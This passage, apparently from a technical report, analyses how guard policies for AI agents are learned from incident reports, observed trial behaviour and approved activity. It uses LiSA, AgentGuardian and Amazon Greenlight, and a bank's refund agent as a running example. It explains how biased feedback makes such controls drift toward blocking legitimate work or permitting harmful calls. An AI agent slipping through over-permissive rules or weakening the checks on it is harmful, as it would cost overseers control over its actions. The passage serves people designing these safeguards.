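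LiSA counts the reports for and against each policy. If s reports support it and c contradict it, LiSA models the policy's reliability with a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a proportion. The policy's score is the 5th percentile of that distribution, so under the model's assumptions, the policy's true reliability has a 95% chance of being above the score. LiSA uses the policy only if the score is at least 0.55.

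| Reports for | Reports against | Share in favour | Score | Used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.22 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.61 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | 86% | 0.53 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 0.57 | Yes |

If LiSA used only the share in favour, a single report would give a policy a perfect score.

Sometimes similar requests call for opposite decisions. For example, coworkers may share information to coordinate routine work, but they may not share a client's insurance details with someone who doesn't need them. In such cases LiSA writes narrower rules for the allowed and forbidden requests. It also periodically rebuilds its policies from all the reports, instead of only adding new policies, so it can merge duplicates and find policies that have become too broad.

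In simulations on three benchmarks, LiSA raised the average F1 score from 0.818 to 0.962. Waiting for evidence helps most when some reports are wrong. When Kim and colleagues reversed 20% of the reported labels at random, LiSA's score fell to 0.917, compared with 0.883 when the evidence requirement was based only on the share in favour and 0.854 when there was no requirement.

However, the simulation produced a report for every mistake, whether the guard had wrongly allowed or wrongly refused something. Real reports may be one-sided. Suppose a proposed rule to refuse a certain type of refund would be right in 60 of 100 cases. If the bank received a report about every case, the score would be about 0.52 and LiSA would not use the rule. If the bank instead received reports about 80% of the bad refunds but only 10% of the wrongful refusals, it would have 48 reports for the rule and four against.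 The score would then be above 0.8, and LiSA would use a rule that is wrong 40% of the time.

The bias could also run the other way if wrongful denials draw more complaints than wrongful approvals, as probably happened with Colorado's benefits. Kim and colleagues tested only random label errors, which don't have this effect. Their main results also combine both types of error into one score, so it isn't clear how much each fell.

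LiSA's policies are guidance for a model, not policy code, but a bank could use the same score to decide which proposed code changes to consider.

### Learning from ordinary behaviour

Software can learn a policy from what an agent normally does, without waiting for mistakes. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev et al., 2026) observes an agent during a controlled trial phase and derives limits on its later tool calls. If the policy permits only what the agent did in the trial, it starts out strict, and further observation can only expand what it permits.

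A policy learned from requests observed during a trial can block legitimate requests and allow harmful ones from the start. A kind of legitimate request that makes up 1% of traffic has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 observed requests, in which case the policy will block it. An equally common kind of harmful request has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and the policy will treat it as normal unless someone notices and removes it. A longer trial makes it less likely that the policy will block legitimate requests but more likely that it will allow harmful ones.

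Amazon's Greenlight uses logs of past behaviour as well as written rules. It denies access to all tools and network addresses by default. According to Pogorelec, teams can later supply records of recent activity, and Greenlight proposes updates for them to approve. Before they accept a change, they can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block.

This preview addresses the main weakness of learning from incidents because it can reveal overblocking before a rule takes effect. If the bank previewed a ban on refunds, the list would include every recorded refund. The preview may still understate the effect on rare requests and on work that agents have already stopped attempting. Someone also has to judge which of the listed calls were legitimate.

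Greenlight's updates may tend to make policies more permissive. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) reports AWS's claim that agents will need to escalate fewer cases to people as the rules improve. Clearer prohibitions could account for some of that reduction, but an update that lets the agent do what a person used to approve expands what the policy permits. A list of blocked calls is little help in judging such an update because it doesn't show what the update newly allows.

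Greenlight's solver offers some protection by checking possible sequences of calls for any that break a rule, and by looking for permissions that seem harmless alone but are dangerous together. But an update can pass if no other rule forbids what it newly allows, so the decision rests with whoever approves the update. Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS, warns that people who approve an agent's actions one by one eventually miss things. The same could happen with a steady stream of rule updates. Neither article gives error rates for policies that Greenlight has revised.

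### Choosing feedback and acceptance tests

The direction of drift depends on the evidence, the permitted changes and the test that a change must pass.

| Evidence | Permitted changes | Acceptance test | Likely drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents only | New or broader prohibitions | The incident can't happen again | Towards overblocking |
| Activity in which a model looks for failures | New prohibitions | The number of violations doesn't rise | Towards useless rules, and overblocking if they match legitimate calls |
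| Approvals or ordinary behaviour | New permits or narrower prohibitions | The approved or observed call goes through | Towards over-permission |
| Reports that mostly concern one kind of error | Any | Enough reports support the change | Towards the error that people report less |
| Labelled calls that represent both kinds of error | Any | Total errors fall | No built-in direction |

The last row is the best of these, but the labels are hard to get. A representative sample must include both calls that the engine blocked and calls that it allowed, whether or not anyone complained. The bank can't get a representative set of allowed calls by waiting for incidents, because some bad refunds go unnoticed. It would have to pick allowed calls at random and have a person check them against the written policy.

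Tests that the bank writes itself can fill some gaps if they include both requests to allow and requests to deny. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a way for customers who have written tests in ordinary language to improve their policies. This method applies to the service that checks a chatbot's answers, not to tool calls, but the same approach could work for policy code. If software revises a policy until it passes such tests, the policy may get worse in cases the tests don't cover.

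Before adding a prohibition, the bank should confirm that the violation was real and then run the whole revised policy on known legitimate calls. Before adding a permit or narrowing a prohibition, it should run the revised policy on known forbidden calls. If the policy is in Cedar, a solver can also find requests that the new version allows but the old one didn't.

The total number of errors can still hide a bad tradeoff, because it counts a wrongly delayed $20 refund the same as a fraudulent $900 one. The bank has to decide how many wrongful denials it will accept to prevent one wrongful payment. This is easy for the split refund, because limiting the total refunded on each charge prevents the same fraud as the $400 limit and delays far fewer honest customers. It would still delay some, such as someone with two legitimate partial refunds on one large purchase, who would need a supervisor's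 approval. If many of these customers turned up in the sample of denials, the bank could reconsider the limit.
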